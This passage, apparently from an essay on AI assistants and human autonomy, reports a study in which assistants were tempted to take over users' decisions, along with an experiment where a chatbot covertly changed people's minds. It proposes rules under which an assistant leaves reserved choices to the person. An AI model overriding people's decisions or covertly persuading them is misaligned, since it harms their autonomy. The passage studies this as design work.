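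Training on people's approval may not solve this problem either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over, generated up to 32 replies to each, and picked the reply that scored highest on a model Anthropic had trained to rate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This barely changed how often the replies were disempowering.

It would probably be better to ask people in advance which kinds of decisions they want to make themselves. Someone could say once that she never wants help with messages to her husband and doesn't care who orders lunch. The assistant would then interrupt her less often with questions, a problem that concerned Ellis and colleagues, and she would not have to decide in the middle of a quarrel. She may not foresee every case, so she needs to be able to change her instructions.

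Designers could also forbid the assistant from overriding her. Heitzig and Potham mention that a robot could use their measure as a constraint, for example by never letting people's long-term power fall below its starting level. That would not protect the diner's choice of dinner, because ordering for her raises her count from three to five. To protect it, the constraint would have to forbid the assistant from settling any matter she has reserved for herself, whatever the effect on her options. The assistant would then leave her to order even if she missed all five activities, unless she told it to go ahead.

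A rule like this respects the process aspect of freedom, at least in the assistant's own conduct, and gives the diner the kind of authority that Darwall thinks adults have over their own meals. It needs exceptions. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, and think that keeping people safe should come before empowering them in those cases.

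The rule also doesn't limit persuasion, since a person whose values the assistant has changed can still make all her own decisions. But forbidding all influence would rule out much of the help people ask for. A friend who explains the dishes to the diner also changes what she wants, but she can question his reasons and order something else. The participants in the chatbot experiment had much less chance to do this, because they didn't know anyone was trying to change their minds.
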